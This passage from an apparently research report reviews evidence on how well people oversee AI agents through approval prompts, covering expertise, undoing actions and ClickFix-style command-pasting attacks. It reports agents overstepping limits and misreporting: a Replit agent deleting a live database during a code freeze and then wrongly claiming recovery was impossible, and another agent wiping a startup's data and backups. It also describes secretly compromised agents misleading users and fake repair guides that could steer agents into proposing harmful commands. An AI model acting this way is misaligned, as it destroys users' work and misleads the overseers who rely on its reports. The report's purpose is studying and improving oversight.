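People also become experts in using a particular agent, and this seems to change how they supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

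Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps because they have a better sense of when to intervene.

That may be true, but we can't learn much about danger from the reasons people interrupted. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People may also interrupt too late, since a deletion can take less than a second. Those who stay for 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start, so the figures don't show how much any one person changed.

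Knowing about the risks doesn't reliably make people more careful either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. Heavy users of agents probably hear about more incidents and also face more approval prompts, so this finding doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. Still, it casts doubt on the hope that better-informed developers will look more closely.

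Programming skill appears to help people oversee coding agents more than practice with agents does. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who rated their own Python skills more highly were better at overseeing a coding agent, while experience with agent tools made no detectable difference. The participants were checking finished code, which they could read and run, so the result may not apply to judging a command before it runs. Programming skill may also fade with AI use. One of the regular AI users interviewed before the experiment said that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

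### When the agent itself misleads

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of technical and other users so far. The researchers secretly compromised AI agents and had 303 people complete tasks with them on a platform called HAT-Lab. Each person did three of nine scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate or writing a medical report. In one scenario, the agent recommended a malicious software package, and in another it quoted an inflated price for a rival ride service. The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable".

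The paper's two headline figures both come from the condition with the weakest warning, a disclaimer at the start. In that condition, 8.6% of participants answered "Yes" or "Unsure" when asked about anything unusual, and 2.7% also described correctly what had gone wrong. In one passage the paper calls the 2.7% a perception rate, which appears to be an error.

The paper describes both figures as shares of participants, but they are correct only as shares of completed tasks. The 183 people in that condition completed 549 tasks, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. The share of participants who noticed something in at least one task was higher, at 28% (85 of 303), although some of them had seen stronger warnings.

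Technical professionals noticed slightly less than other users under all three types of warning:

| Warning | Technical professionals | General users |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside each answer | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts the task | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Experts also did worse than general users on the two tasks that involved code. None of the experts noticed anything wrong when the agent recommended the malicious package, compared with 8.1% of general users. When the agent gave a flawed assessment of a job candidate's code, 9.1% of experts and 13.5% of general users noticed something wrong.

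Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They argue that all users concentrate on finishing the task and have little attention left for security, and that professionals also use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output while assuming the agent itself is working properly. One participant trusted the AI to "get the logic right" and looked only for simple syntax errors. People who felt very able to spot AI problems did no better than those who felt less able, noticing something in 8.0% of tasks compared with 8.9%.

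The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that professionals do *worse* is weak. Li and colleagues report no significance test for the gap. If each task counts as a separate observation, a difference as large as that between 6.8% and 9.6% would occur about one time in four even if the groups were equally good. The code-task results probably depend on a few answers, since 8.1% could be three people out of 37. The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes, with about 100 people per condition in the method description but 183, 60 and 60 in the results.

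Li and colleagues intended the code tasks for people with a relevant background, including those with more than three years of coding experience. Many of the "general users" who did these tasks may therefore have been able to code, in which case the comparison is between two groups with some expertise.

Every task also involved a compromised agent, so we can't tell how often either group would have reported something odd about a normal one. A person who rarely sees code may answer "Unsure" because all of it looks unusual. That would raise the general users' score even if they were no better at noticing deception.

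What the experiment does make unlikely is a *large* advantage for professionals. That is still a significant finding, because many people would expect one.

Noticing deception is a broader task than predicting what an action will do. If an agent proposes to install the malicious package, a programmer could correctly predict that the command will download the package and run its code, and still approve it without noticing that it is the wrong package. HAT-Lab tested whether people noticed such things in an agent's work. It did not ask them what a proposed command would change, so its figures don't measure comprehension or how often people catch bad actions at approval prompts.

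### People without technical knowledge

The 31 people in the study by Shome and colleagues had never used an agent, but most used chatbots daily or almost daily, and 25 had at least a bachelor's degree. Each person spent 20 minutes apiece on two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and budgeting $2,000 for personal development.

Even so, many participants couldn't follow what the agent was doing. One saw "scrolling down" and "clicking element" in the log and couldn't tell whether something had gone wrong or this was just jargon. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, and many of those using Operator, OpenAI's agent, didn't realise it and blamed the website, their security settings or themselves. Participants still rated the agents mostly as good or excellent on a standard usability questionnaire, so people can be satisfied with an agent they can't supervise.

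Unfamiliar tools could also make people suspicious for no good reason. One participant became less confident that the agent would produce the slides after seeing it write HTML and JavaScript, the languages of web pages, although an agent can make good slides with them. The same reaction might lead someone to refuse a harmless command at an approval prompt.

But participants could spot problems that took only everyday knowledge to notice. One questioned an offer to rent a Fiat 500 for $10 a day and wondered how the company made any money. Another noticed that the agent hadn't asked whether he wanted one bed or two. If a prompt describes an action in terms of prices, people and dates, a non-technical reviewer may be able to judge well whether the action fits the request.

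No published experiment appears to have asked people who don't program to predict what shell commands will do. Yan's participants only decided whether to allow actions. The closest study is the user test in *RACONTEUR* (2024), which describes a program that explains shell commands in ordinary language. Its participants included people at an "elementary" level, meaning up to three years of shell experience. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation helped them understand a command and decide whether it was malicious, but these ratings don't measure whether they were right about what the command does.

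A little training may not close this gap. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes a class exercise in which students audited skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. After the exercise, six of the 11 respondents gave more specific answers about what to check, including how the agent behaves as well as what the code does. But one student had seen the setting `persistence=true` and "did not connect" it to the agent running continuously in the background. Eleven respondents are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are.

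### Which judgements benefit from expertise

The evidence that expertise helps is strongest for finding faults in finished code. People can read the code at their own pace, run it and test their suspicions, and knowing how to program helps them decide what to try. Experienced SQL users also often found errors by reading the query itself, while novices relied on explanations. But experts still miss errors. Programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues accepted half of the incorrect assertions, and experienced spreadsheet developers overlook errors too.

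Expertise is less useful when the prompt leaves out the deciding facts, as it does when a command starts a script. An expert knows to open the script, but this helps only if they do it. Players of the browser game usually approved `npm run analyze` even when its script was visible.

Nobody seems to have measured how much expertise helps people predict the effects of a proposed command. Anthropic published no breakdown of its 1,053 testers by skill, and the game's published results don't separate programmers from other players. Comparing catch rates wouldn't be enough, because experts might catch more harmful actions only by refusing more actions overall, a possibility also raised in the phishing study.

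A useful experiment would have programmers and non-programmers predict the effects of the same harmful and harmless commands. It should also vary whose files the commands affect. When a command affects an accountant's files, a programmer knows more about the command but the accountant knows more about what would be lost, and no study has tested which of them makes the better decision.

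## Can users tell which actions can be undone?

An accountant who can't read a command may not need to if she knows she can undo whatever it does. If she approved a mistake, she could fix it in a few minutes. But she has to know beforehand which mistakes she can undo, and that depends not only on the action but also on whether copies exist, what permissions she has and what other people have done since.

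### Three conditions for an exact undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, call an action reversible if it meets three conditions for returning things to exactly how they were. First, a version history, a backup or something similar must have recorded the earlier state in full. Second, the user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

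An action that fails one of these conditions may still be compensable, meaning that a known further step leads to a state the user accepts as equivalent. That step must take a limited amount of money, time or effort, and the user must be able to know how much in advance. An action is irreversible if nothing can undo its effects or make up for them.

Suppose an agent rewrites a paragraph in a private report. The word processor kept the previous version, the user owns the file, and nobody else has opened it. She can fully undo the change by restoring the old version. If the word processor hadn't saved that version, she would have to reconstruct the original paragraph from memory.

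Suppose the agent pays a $400 invoice twice and the supplier refunds the second payment. The user's balance is right again, but she was $400 short for a week, and her bank statement shows the extra payment and the refund. If she accepts that, the payment was compensable. If the shortfall made her miss the rent, the refund doesn't cover her whole loss. The refund also depends on the supplier's cooperation. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells a tool for rewinding agents' changes, gives bank transfers as an example of an action that is harder to undo.

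Finally, suppose the agent posts a customer's phone number on a public page, and the user deletes the post ten minutes later. The page looks as it did before, but anyone who read the post may still have the number. Waghmare and Sufi classify the deliberate sending of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message.

Whether an action can be undone is separate from how much harm it does. A thank-you email is irreversible but harmless, while a reversible change to a shop's website can lose a day's orders before somebody restores the old version. A reviewer who refused every irreversible action would therefore refuse many harmless ones. The word "delete" is also a poor guide to whether an action can be undone, although it makes many practitioners cautious. A user can often restore a deleted file from its version history, but can't take back an email that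 the recipient has read.

### What people think happens when they press Delete

For *If I press delete, it's gone* (2018), Murillo, Kramm and colleagues at Google asked 22 people in Germany to draw what happens after someone presses Delete. Four people described only what they could see on the screen, where you select an item, press the button, and it disappears. They thought deletion took seconds. The other 18 also thought of servers or "the cloud" behind the screen, and most expected deletion to take longer.

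Knowing about the servers didn't help people much in predicting what would remain. Only seven of the 22 mentioned backups, and only seven mentioned that other users might hold a copy. Answers also differed greatly by type of item. Eleven people said an email might also be stored with its recipient, but only three said the same of social media posts, and nine said a deleted post was gone.

People also overlooked ways to recover deleted data. Many thought that companies kept backups, but only two people discussing email and one discussing social media thought these might help users recover something they had deleted by accident. The sample is small, and someone who didn't mention backups may still have known about them. But Murillo and colleagues gave credit for even a brief or inaccurate mention, so the counts may also overstate people's understanding.

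In *User Perception and Expectations on Deleting Instant Messages*, Schnitzler, Utz and colleagues compared what people expected to happen when they deleted a message with what actually happened. In February 2018, they recruited 125 people at a German university cafeteria and asked each to send a message from a supplied phone and then delete it. After a questionnaire, they showed each person what remained on the recipient's phone.

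| App | What deleting did at the time | People who said the result matched their expectation |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Let the sender choose between "Delete for me" and "Delete for everyone" | 80% |
| Facebook Messenger | Removed the message only from the sender's history | 71% |
| Skype | Removed the message from everyone's history | 49% |

Ten people who used Messenger expected the message to disappear from the recipient's phone, but it didn't. Ten other people were surprised that a message had disappeared. The gap between WhatsApp and Skype is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other gaps could be. People reported whether the result matched their expectation only after seeing it, so some may have overstated how well they had predicted it.

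WhatsApp probably did best because its buttons described the effect, but eight of 39 people were still surprised. Some hadn't expected the notice that replaces a deleted message. "Delete for everyone" also removes messages that the recipient has already read, but the recipient may still remember them.

The effects of deleting a file can be harder to judge in cloud storage, where several people may share a folder. Ramokapane, Rashid and Such (2017) interviewed 26 users for *I feel stupid I can't delete* and traced their failures to delete things to missing information, an incomplete understanding of how the cloud works and badly designed interfaces. Some participants didn't realise that deleting a file from a shared folder would affect everyone who used it. Others avoided deleting anything from shared folders because they weren't sure what would happen.

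*What Users Want From Cloud Deletion and the Information They Need* (Ramokapane, Such and Rashid, 2022), a later study by the same researchers, reviews earlier findings that differ between groups. Most users in one study knew that they could recover deleted files for some time, but younger participants in another believed that deletion was instant and permanent. The 20 users in the 2022 study wanted some files gone at once and others recoverable for longer than current services allow.

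These mistakes would have different effects at an approval prompt. A reviewer who wrongly thinks a file can be recovered will approve its deletion too readily. One who wrongly thinks deleting a post removes it completely may let an agent publish something risky, expecting to delete it later if needed. One who wrongly thinks a deleted file can't be recovered may refuse a harmless deletion, or fail to look for the file afterwards, which is how Davidov nearly lost his family photos.

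### When the agent or the backup is wrong

Users can ask an agent whether an action can be undone, but its answer may be unreliable. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools write software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing.

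The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, it said that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Both statements were wrong, and the rollback worked. Replit's spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" and that the company had since made it search Replit's documentation to make its answers more accurate.

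A careful reader of Replit's documentation could have been unsure whether a rollback would restore Lemkin's live database. The documentation already described a rollback that reversed "any database changes", but the same passage says that a rollback affects the "development environment", and Replit began separating development and live databases automatically only after the incident. The Stack's suggestion that Lemkin should have read the documentation himself is therefore a little harsh. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer from the agent.

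In April 2026, an agent deleted the volume, or storage unit, that held both the live database and the backups of a startup called PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway, the company hosting the data, required no confirmation for the single request that did this. A person who approved the deletion because there were backups would have wrongly expected to be able to restore the data from them.

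Tom's Hardware reports that Railway at first indicated it couldn't recover the data, but later restored it, apparently in full. The deletion still failed the second condition for an exact undo, because PocketOS couldn't restore the data without Railway's help. From the outside, the data had looked safe, then lost, and then turned out to be recoverable.

### Rating 536 tools

To settle such questions in advance, Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools that agents can call and sorted the tools into five classes by what it would take to recover from a successful call. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the ratings and left two undecided for lack of evidence.

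| Class | What recovery takes | Tools in the registry | Sufi's ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the tool changes nothing | 333 | 28 of 34 |
| Restorable | The user can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| Compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | 18 | 5 of 16 |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 | 11 of 33 |
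| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | 115 | 30 of 34 |

Of the 148 ratings, 75 (50.7%) matched the registry. Sufi chose a more serious class than the registry for 67 and a less serious one for 6.

The 50.7% doesn't measure accuracy, because neither set of ratings can be assumed correct. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with help from an AI, and for 139 of the 148 ratings, Sufi approved an AI's suggestions in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong. The AI rated a browser search tool as having no effect, but the tool can write its output to a file. Sufi is also a co-author, so these ratings weren't an independent check.

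The sample isn't representative either. Sufi reviewed all the restorable and compensable tools but only about a tenth of those with no effect. If the match rates in each class held across the whole registry, about 74% of all ratings would match.

In the review, the two sets of ratings disagreed mostly in the three middle classes, where only 17 of 80 ratings matched (21%), compared with 58 of 68 (85%) in the two extreme classes. Of the 31 tools that the registry listed as restorable, Sufi moved 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and five to irreversible.

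Many of the disagreements came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change, who could reverse it and whether to allow for things going wrong. For example, the registry's rules ignore incidental notifications, so somebody who counts them will rate an edited calendar entry as more serious. Tighter definitions might therefore resolve some of the disagreement. But the facts behind these assumptions vary between users, and an approval prompt rarely shows them. A reviewer with a few seconds to decide would probably find the middle classes at least as hard as a co-author with an AI's help did.

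Existing labels on tools don't reliably show which actions can be undone. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their five classes, the result differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Developers can't label an action as compensable, so the labels don't distinguish a refundable charge from a final one.

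Assigning each tool a single reversibility class may be too crude. In another test, Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab without saving and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored text from a box that allowed formatting. Users couldn't tell from a "Close tab" approval prompt alone whether their draft would be recoverable.

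### When undoing one change destroys another

Even a successful undo can do damage if someone has worked on the same material since the original action. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small files and databases they made for the purpose.

In the file test, an agent edited a document, a second person edited it afterwards, and the user then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This removed the agent's mistake, but in all eight trials it also erased the second person's work. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and stopped without changing the file when they were on the same line.

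The database test is more troubling because the damage is harder to notice. An agent creates a table, someone adds a row to it, and the user undoes the agent's action by deleting the table, which also deletes the new row. A check against the original state would still pass, because the database looks as it did before the agent acted.

A Git test failed in a different way. An agent saved a new version of a project, and then a colleague saved another. The usual command for stepping back one version removed the colleague's version from the history instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file remained on disk.

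Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose problems, so the results don't show how often an undo goes wrong in practice. They do show that an action a reviewer correctly judged reversible when approving it can become irreversible within an hour. Replit's rollback has the same limitation. It discards everything that has changed since the chosen checkpoint, so the longer a user takes to notice a mistake, the more work they may lose by rolling back.

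### What people want to approve, and what they accept afterwards

People seem to want more control when an action looks final. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

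| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In their written comments, all 20 students objected to OpenClaw sending the email without showing it to them first. One admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still wanted a safeguard against "taking final actions" before a person had reviewed them. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret," meaning that the user thinks the agent did the job well enough but wishes it had asked before acting.

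They suggest that the students reacted to an action that was irreversible and visible to others, rather than to high stakes, but the comparison behind this is weak. They label both the email and the submission check as irreversible, yet in the submission check the agent only identified a file, and the student could verify the answer before submitting anything. The students may therefore have reacted to the agent acting rather than advising. The email also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the other tasks, which could explain some of the lost trust. Every student did the tasks in the same order, which could also have affected the results.

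The students' discomfort wasn't closely tied to whether an action could be undone, either. When the agent planned a schedule, it also saved the schedule as a new file, and eight of the 20 said this surprised them. Deleting an unwanted file is easy, so they were probably bothered that the agent hadn't mentioned it.

Most people already know they can't unsend an email, so the study doesn't show whether the students could judge less familiar actions, such as deleting a storage volume or rolling back a database. Participants with less technical knowledge might have answered differently.

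When an exact undo isn't possible, someone has to decide what repair would be good enough. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 judgements in which people read about harm an agent had caused and chose between two plans for dealing with it. Participants generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs, even if these were less thorough or did less to prevent the harm from happening again.

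But when two people independently judged each of 130 pairs of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (κ = 0.15). Whether an action is "compensable" depends on what the affected user will accept. If people disagree this much about repairs, the developer of an approval prompt can't safely decide for all of them that a refund or a correction makes up for a mistake. The people in the study were also judging invented harms to somebody else, and they might want a more thorough repair if the files or the money were their own.

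Some of the harms the researchers used to test agents can be only partly repaired. In one, an agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel instead of a private one for accountants. The agent then deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the right channel and tells the people concerned. It could hardly do more, but any colleague who opened the spreadsheet before the message was deleted has already seen its contents.

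## What do attacks that make people paste commands show?

Since early 2024, criminals have been stealing passwords by persuading people to run harmful commands on their own computers, a technique security companies call ClickFix. Victims can't undo the theft once a password has been copied. The technique gives some idea of how people outside a laboratory treat commands they can't read, although it doesn't involve an agent or an approval prompt.

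### How the trick works

A ClickFix page presents a problem, such as a document that won't open or a check that the visitor is human, with a few steps that supposedly solve it. Following them means opening a system window that runs commands, pasting in a line of text and pressing Enter. The line typically downloads malware, often a program that sends saved passwords to the attacker.

Many victims never knowingly copy the command they paste. Microsoft analyzed a page that imitated a check by Cloudflare, which protects websites from automated traffic. When the visitor ticked "Verify you are human", the page played a short animation and put a command on the clipboard, the computer's temporary store for copied text. Inside UCR's *Beware of ClickFix Cybersecurity Attacks* (2026) calls this "pastejacking".

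The next steps can also hide the fact that the visitor is pasting a command. In a Windows example from the University of Florida's *ClickFix Attacks*, the visitor has to press the Windows key and R, then Ctrl and V "in the verification window", then Enter. The instructions don't contain the word "paste" or "command", so a person who doesn't know these shortcuts may not realise that they have run a command. The university's Mac example does mention a command, but the page displays a harmless-looking line about not being a robot, and the copy button copies a different line. Microsoft found that attackers often add similar wording to the Windows command itself, so that part of it looks like confirmation of the check.

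Even someone who read the whole command would learn little about its effects. In a campaign that Microsoft followed in 2025, attackers used a fake Portuguese tax site to persuade visitors to run a command that only fetched a script. That script wrote a second, which fetched a third, which inspected the computer and scheduled a restart. After the restart, another program was supposed to install malware aimed at banking details, but the attackers had disabled the line that downloaded it. `npm run analyze` is indirect in the same way, but here the attackers made the command indirect on purpose. Attackers also scramble their commands to get past security software, which makes the commands unreadable to people as well.

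### What the scale figures count

Microsoft estimated in 2025 that ClickFix campaigns were targeting thousands of devices every day, but it didn't estimate how many the attackers infected. It also described advertisements on pirate film sites that could send tens of thousands of visitors a day, perhaps hundreds of thousands, to a collection of scam pages, only one of which was a ClickFix page.

Microsoft's latest *Digital Defense Report* (2026) lists ClickFix-style deception among the heavily exploited ways into organisations. According to SC Media, the 2025 edition ranked it the most common. Such a ranking compares only successful break-ins, so it leaves out everyone who saw a ClickFix page and closed it.

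The security company ESET (2026) reports in its *Threat Report* that its products detected fake verification pages, under the name HTML/FakeCaptcha, 108% more often from December 2025 to May 2026 than in the previous six months. This figure doesn't measure how many people would have followed the pages' instructions.

The 108% rise also starts from a low point, and ESET notes that detections remain below their level in early 2025. In the first half of that year, ESET recorded a rise of more than 500%, which brought ClickFix to nearly 8% of all the attacks it blocked. Channel Post MEA's *ESET Threat Report Warns of Rising AI-Driven Attacks, NFC Threats* reports that HTML/FakeCaptcha then "nearly vanished" in the second half, after investigators disrupted Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals had often spread this way. These swings mostly reflect what criminals were doing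 and what ESET's software recognised, since people's gullibility can't have risen, fallen and risen again so sharply within 18 months.

ESET's count is probably incomplete, because its products record the pasted commands and the malware under other names. Adding those detections still wouldn't give a failure rate, since nobody knows how many people saw the pages.

MITRE's *User Execution* (2025), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists groups that have used the technique, including Kimsuky, which ESET links to North Korea. It gives no figures for how often the technique is used. Recorded Future (2026) identified five clusters of ClickFix activity, including some that impersonated the accounting program QuickBooks and the travel site Booking.com. It concluded that the method has become a standard template because it pays so well.

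Many criminals keep using ClickFix, which is good evidence that it works often enough to be worthwhile, but a very low success rate could be enough. If 50,000 people reach a page in one day and one in 500 runs the command, the criminals infect 100 computers, even though 99.8% of visitors don't run it.

### The "nearly 60%" success rate

*The Industrialization of “ClickFix”* (2025), by Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen passwords, reports a far higher figure. It examines ErrTraffic, a kit for making ClickFix pages that a seller called LenAI offered on Russian-language crime forums for $800. The kit garbles the text of a hacked website and offers a button to repair it. According to the report, some campaigns infected nearly 60% of the visitors who interacted with the page.

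The figure comes from the kit's control panel, which showed 34 views and 20 "downloads", or 58.8%. Hudson Rock considers this "likely a test campaign" and doesn't explain who the visitors were. Some of the views may have been the criminals testing their own page. Even if the visitors were 34 unconnected members of the public, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 74%. The panel also lists 69% of its traffic as Windows and 36% as Android, which adds up to 105%.

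In Hudson Rock's table, a "download" is a click on the "Fix" button, which does not mean the device was infected. On a computer, that click copies a command to the clipboard, and the visitor still has to open a system window, paste the command and run it. On an Android phone, the kit offers an app disguised as a browser update, so there may be no command to paste.

The 58.8% figure is the share of views that led to a click on a button in a web page. People click such buttons routinely, and these visitors hadn't yet been asked to run anything when they clicked, so the figure doesn't measure what share of people would run an unknown command.

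### Is there a better estimate?

Companies now sell workplace simulations of ClickFix, but no such simulation or controlled study appears to have published a failure rate along with the number of people tested. Arsen, one of the sellers, describes ClickFix as one of the most trainable threats but gives no figures for how many employees fail before or after training. It also advertises a 517% surge "in 2025 alone", which seems to be ESET's figure for the first half of the year, before detections collapsed. Beauceron Security's *Beauceron Launches Industry-First ClickFix Phishing Simulations* describes a product that records who follows a link and who presses the copy button. A failure rate based on those records would not measure how many people ran the command.

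The closest available figures that count everyone targeted come from simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its own staff a fake scam email. THE Journal's *Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) reports results from Fortra, a security company, covering 14 million recipients. Of these, 5.42% clicked on the link and 1.99% submitted a password. Nearly two-thirds of the people who clicked therefore stopped before the step that would have done harm in a real attack. A ClickFix attack has more steps, so a larger share of people probably drop out before completing it.

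How many people fall for an attack depends heavily on the lure. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. The least effective email fooled 1–2% of recipients, and the most effective fooled over 30%. A single percentage for "people who fall for ClickFix" would probably be misleading, since it would mainly reflect the page the researchers wrote. Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between having recently completed the annual security training and failing a test, which is a reason to doubt Arsen's optimism about training. These results may not apply to pasted commands, because most office workers are used to typing passwords into web pages but not to opening a command window. That unfamiliarity could make them more careful or more dependent on the instructions.

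Researchers could safely test whether people read and understand commands before running them. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants changed security settings on a disposable copy of Windows with help from a chatbot, believing the study was about how useful the chatbot was. For the last two of the five tasks, the researchers secretly switched the chatbot to a version that gave bad advice. A similar study could use a harmless command and record how many people ran it, how many read it first, and what they thought it did.

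### Traps for people who want AI tools

Some newer versions of ClickFix, which ESET calls "AI-fix", target people looking for help from an AI system. Criminals use page-sharing services like Anthropic's Artifacts, OpenAI's Canvas and Microsoft's Copilot Pages to publish troubleshooting guides for invented problems. The guides therefore have genuine Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft addresses, and readers may assume that an AI system wrote the advice.

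In The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac*, the Mac writer Howard Oakley describes following one of these traps on an isolated machine. An advertisement at the top of Google's results led to a page on ChatGPT's real site. The page gave clear instructions for opening Terminal, the Mac's command window, along with a command to copy and an explanation of what it supposedly did. Oakley finds it bizarre that people paste "incomprehensible gibberish" into Terminal, but he thinks they have learned to. Help articles used to explain which menus and buttons to use, while search engines and AI assistants now often give people a command.

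Push Security gave the name InstallFix to a version of ClickFix aimed at developers. Attackers copied the installation page for Claude Code and paid for advertisements to place the copy above the real page. Attackers using ordinary ClickFix have to invent an error, but visitors to this page already wanted to install something. According to Help Net Security's *Fake Claude Code install pages highlight rise of “InstallFix” attacks*, every link on the copied page led to Anthropic's real site, and only the installation instructions were different. Cohen (2026), of the security company Pillar, reports that the campaign targeted both developers and "vibe coders", people who build software by describing it to an AI model without necessarily being able to program.

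InstallFix is harder to resist than a fake human check. A website never needs someone to open a command window to prove they are human, so anyone who knows that can refuse without understanding the command. But the genuine Claude Code page also offers an installation command, and a developer who refused to paste any command from a web page would find it hard to work. The developer has to spot the fraud by noticing the wrong web address or examining the command, which the attackers have scrambled.

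### Apple's check on pasted text

Apple added a check for pasted commands to macOS 26.4, which it released on 24 March 2026. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* explains that an alert appears when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal tries to paste a command from somewhere like a website, chat agent or email. The person can cancel or choose "Paste Anyway". A separate check blocks commands that contain known malware.

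Wardle (2026), a Mac security researcher, worked out how the check operates. *No Paste for You!* explains that macOS pauses the paste and gives Apple's security software the text, the app it came from and the app it is going to. Wardle had added a similar warning to his own free tool, BlockBlock, a month earlier. He complains that Apple reserves the new mechanism for itself, so other companies' tools must rely on cruder methods, such as watching for the keyboard shortcut.

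The macOS Terminal alert, quoted in Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning*, warns that scammers often encourage people to paste text into Terminal, but it doesn't explain the command. This is probably a sensible choice, because someone who can't read a command may still recognise that a web page told them to paste it, which is the situation the alert describes.

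Apple's alert should help less against InstallFix. Apple advises people to continue only if they are certain the command comes from a trusted source, and the victims believe it comes from Anthropic. Developers who use Terminal every day may not see the alert at all.

About two weeks after the release, *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026) described attackers who had moved to another built-in app that the alert didn't cover. Attackers had already made a similar switch on Windows. Early ClickFix pages sent people to Windows Terminal, which warns users when they paste several lines. Microsoft thinks the warning may have put off victims and led attackers to switch to the Run box, a small window that accepts a single command and is unfamiliar to most people.

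These moves are weak, indirect evidence that the warnings work. Attackers would have little reason to abandon a method that still tricked as many people as before, but they may have had other reasons to switch, and Apple hasn't published how many people choose "Paste Anyway".

### How an approval prompt differs

ClickFix shows that many people will run text they can't read when a page gives them a reason to, though they may be a small share of those who see the page. This is evidence about approval prompts only to the extent that the two situations are similar.

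| | Typical ClickFix page | Agent's approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A website the visitor has just reached | An agent the user chose and gave a task |
| What the person sees | A story and some keys to press, sometimes with false text | The proposed action, often with a short description |
| What saying yes takes | Opening a window, pasting and pressing Enter | One click or keystroke |
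| How often the request is harmful | Nearly always | Rarely |
| What refusing costs | The document or page the visitor wanted | A delay to the user's own task |

The second row gives the strongest reason not to treat ClickFix as a test of comprehension. Victims who think they are proving they are human don't know they are running a command, so they haven't misjudged it. An approval prompt at least shows that something is about to run, and normally includes the real text. Some people who fall for ClickFix might therefore refuse the same command at an approval prompt.

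On the other hand, ClickFix demands more effort from its victims than an approval prompt demands from a reviewer. Victims carry on despite having several chances to wonder why a website needs them to open a strange window. A reviewer only has to click to approve a request from a tool they already trust, after dozens of similar requests that did no harm. If a stranger's web page can get people to complete three unfamiliar steps, it should be easy for an agent to get a reviewer to click once.

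ClickFix requests and agent requests differ in how often they are harmful, which affects the advice we can give. The rule "Never paste a command to prove you are human" protects people who know nothing about commands, and they lose nothing by following it. There is no equivalent rule for an agent, because a user who refused every command would have no use for the agent. ClickFix also provides no evidence about how often users block harmless commands, since its victims never have to distinguish a harmful command from a harmless one.

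Approval prompts also usually come with the agent's description of what the command is for, and at least one player of the browser game approved a destructive command because they trusted the description. The agent is normally trying to be accurate, but ESET warns that attackers could easily adapt AI-fix instructions, which they now write for people, to compromise agents. For example, an agent looking up an error message might find a fake repair guide and propose the command in it. The user would see the real command this time, but the explanation would come from their own agent, and people seldom notice when an agent has been compromised.

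## What does research on spreadsheet errors predict about non-technical reviewers?

ClickFix victims mostly run a command without trying to check it. Research on spreadsheets shows how well people without programming training do when they try to check a formula. A formula such as `=SUM(B2:B9)*1.2` is a formal instruction to a computer, much like a short command, and most people who write and check formulas are office workers.

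### Programs by people who aren't programmers

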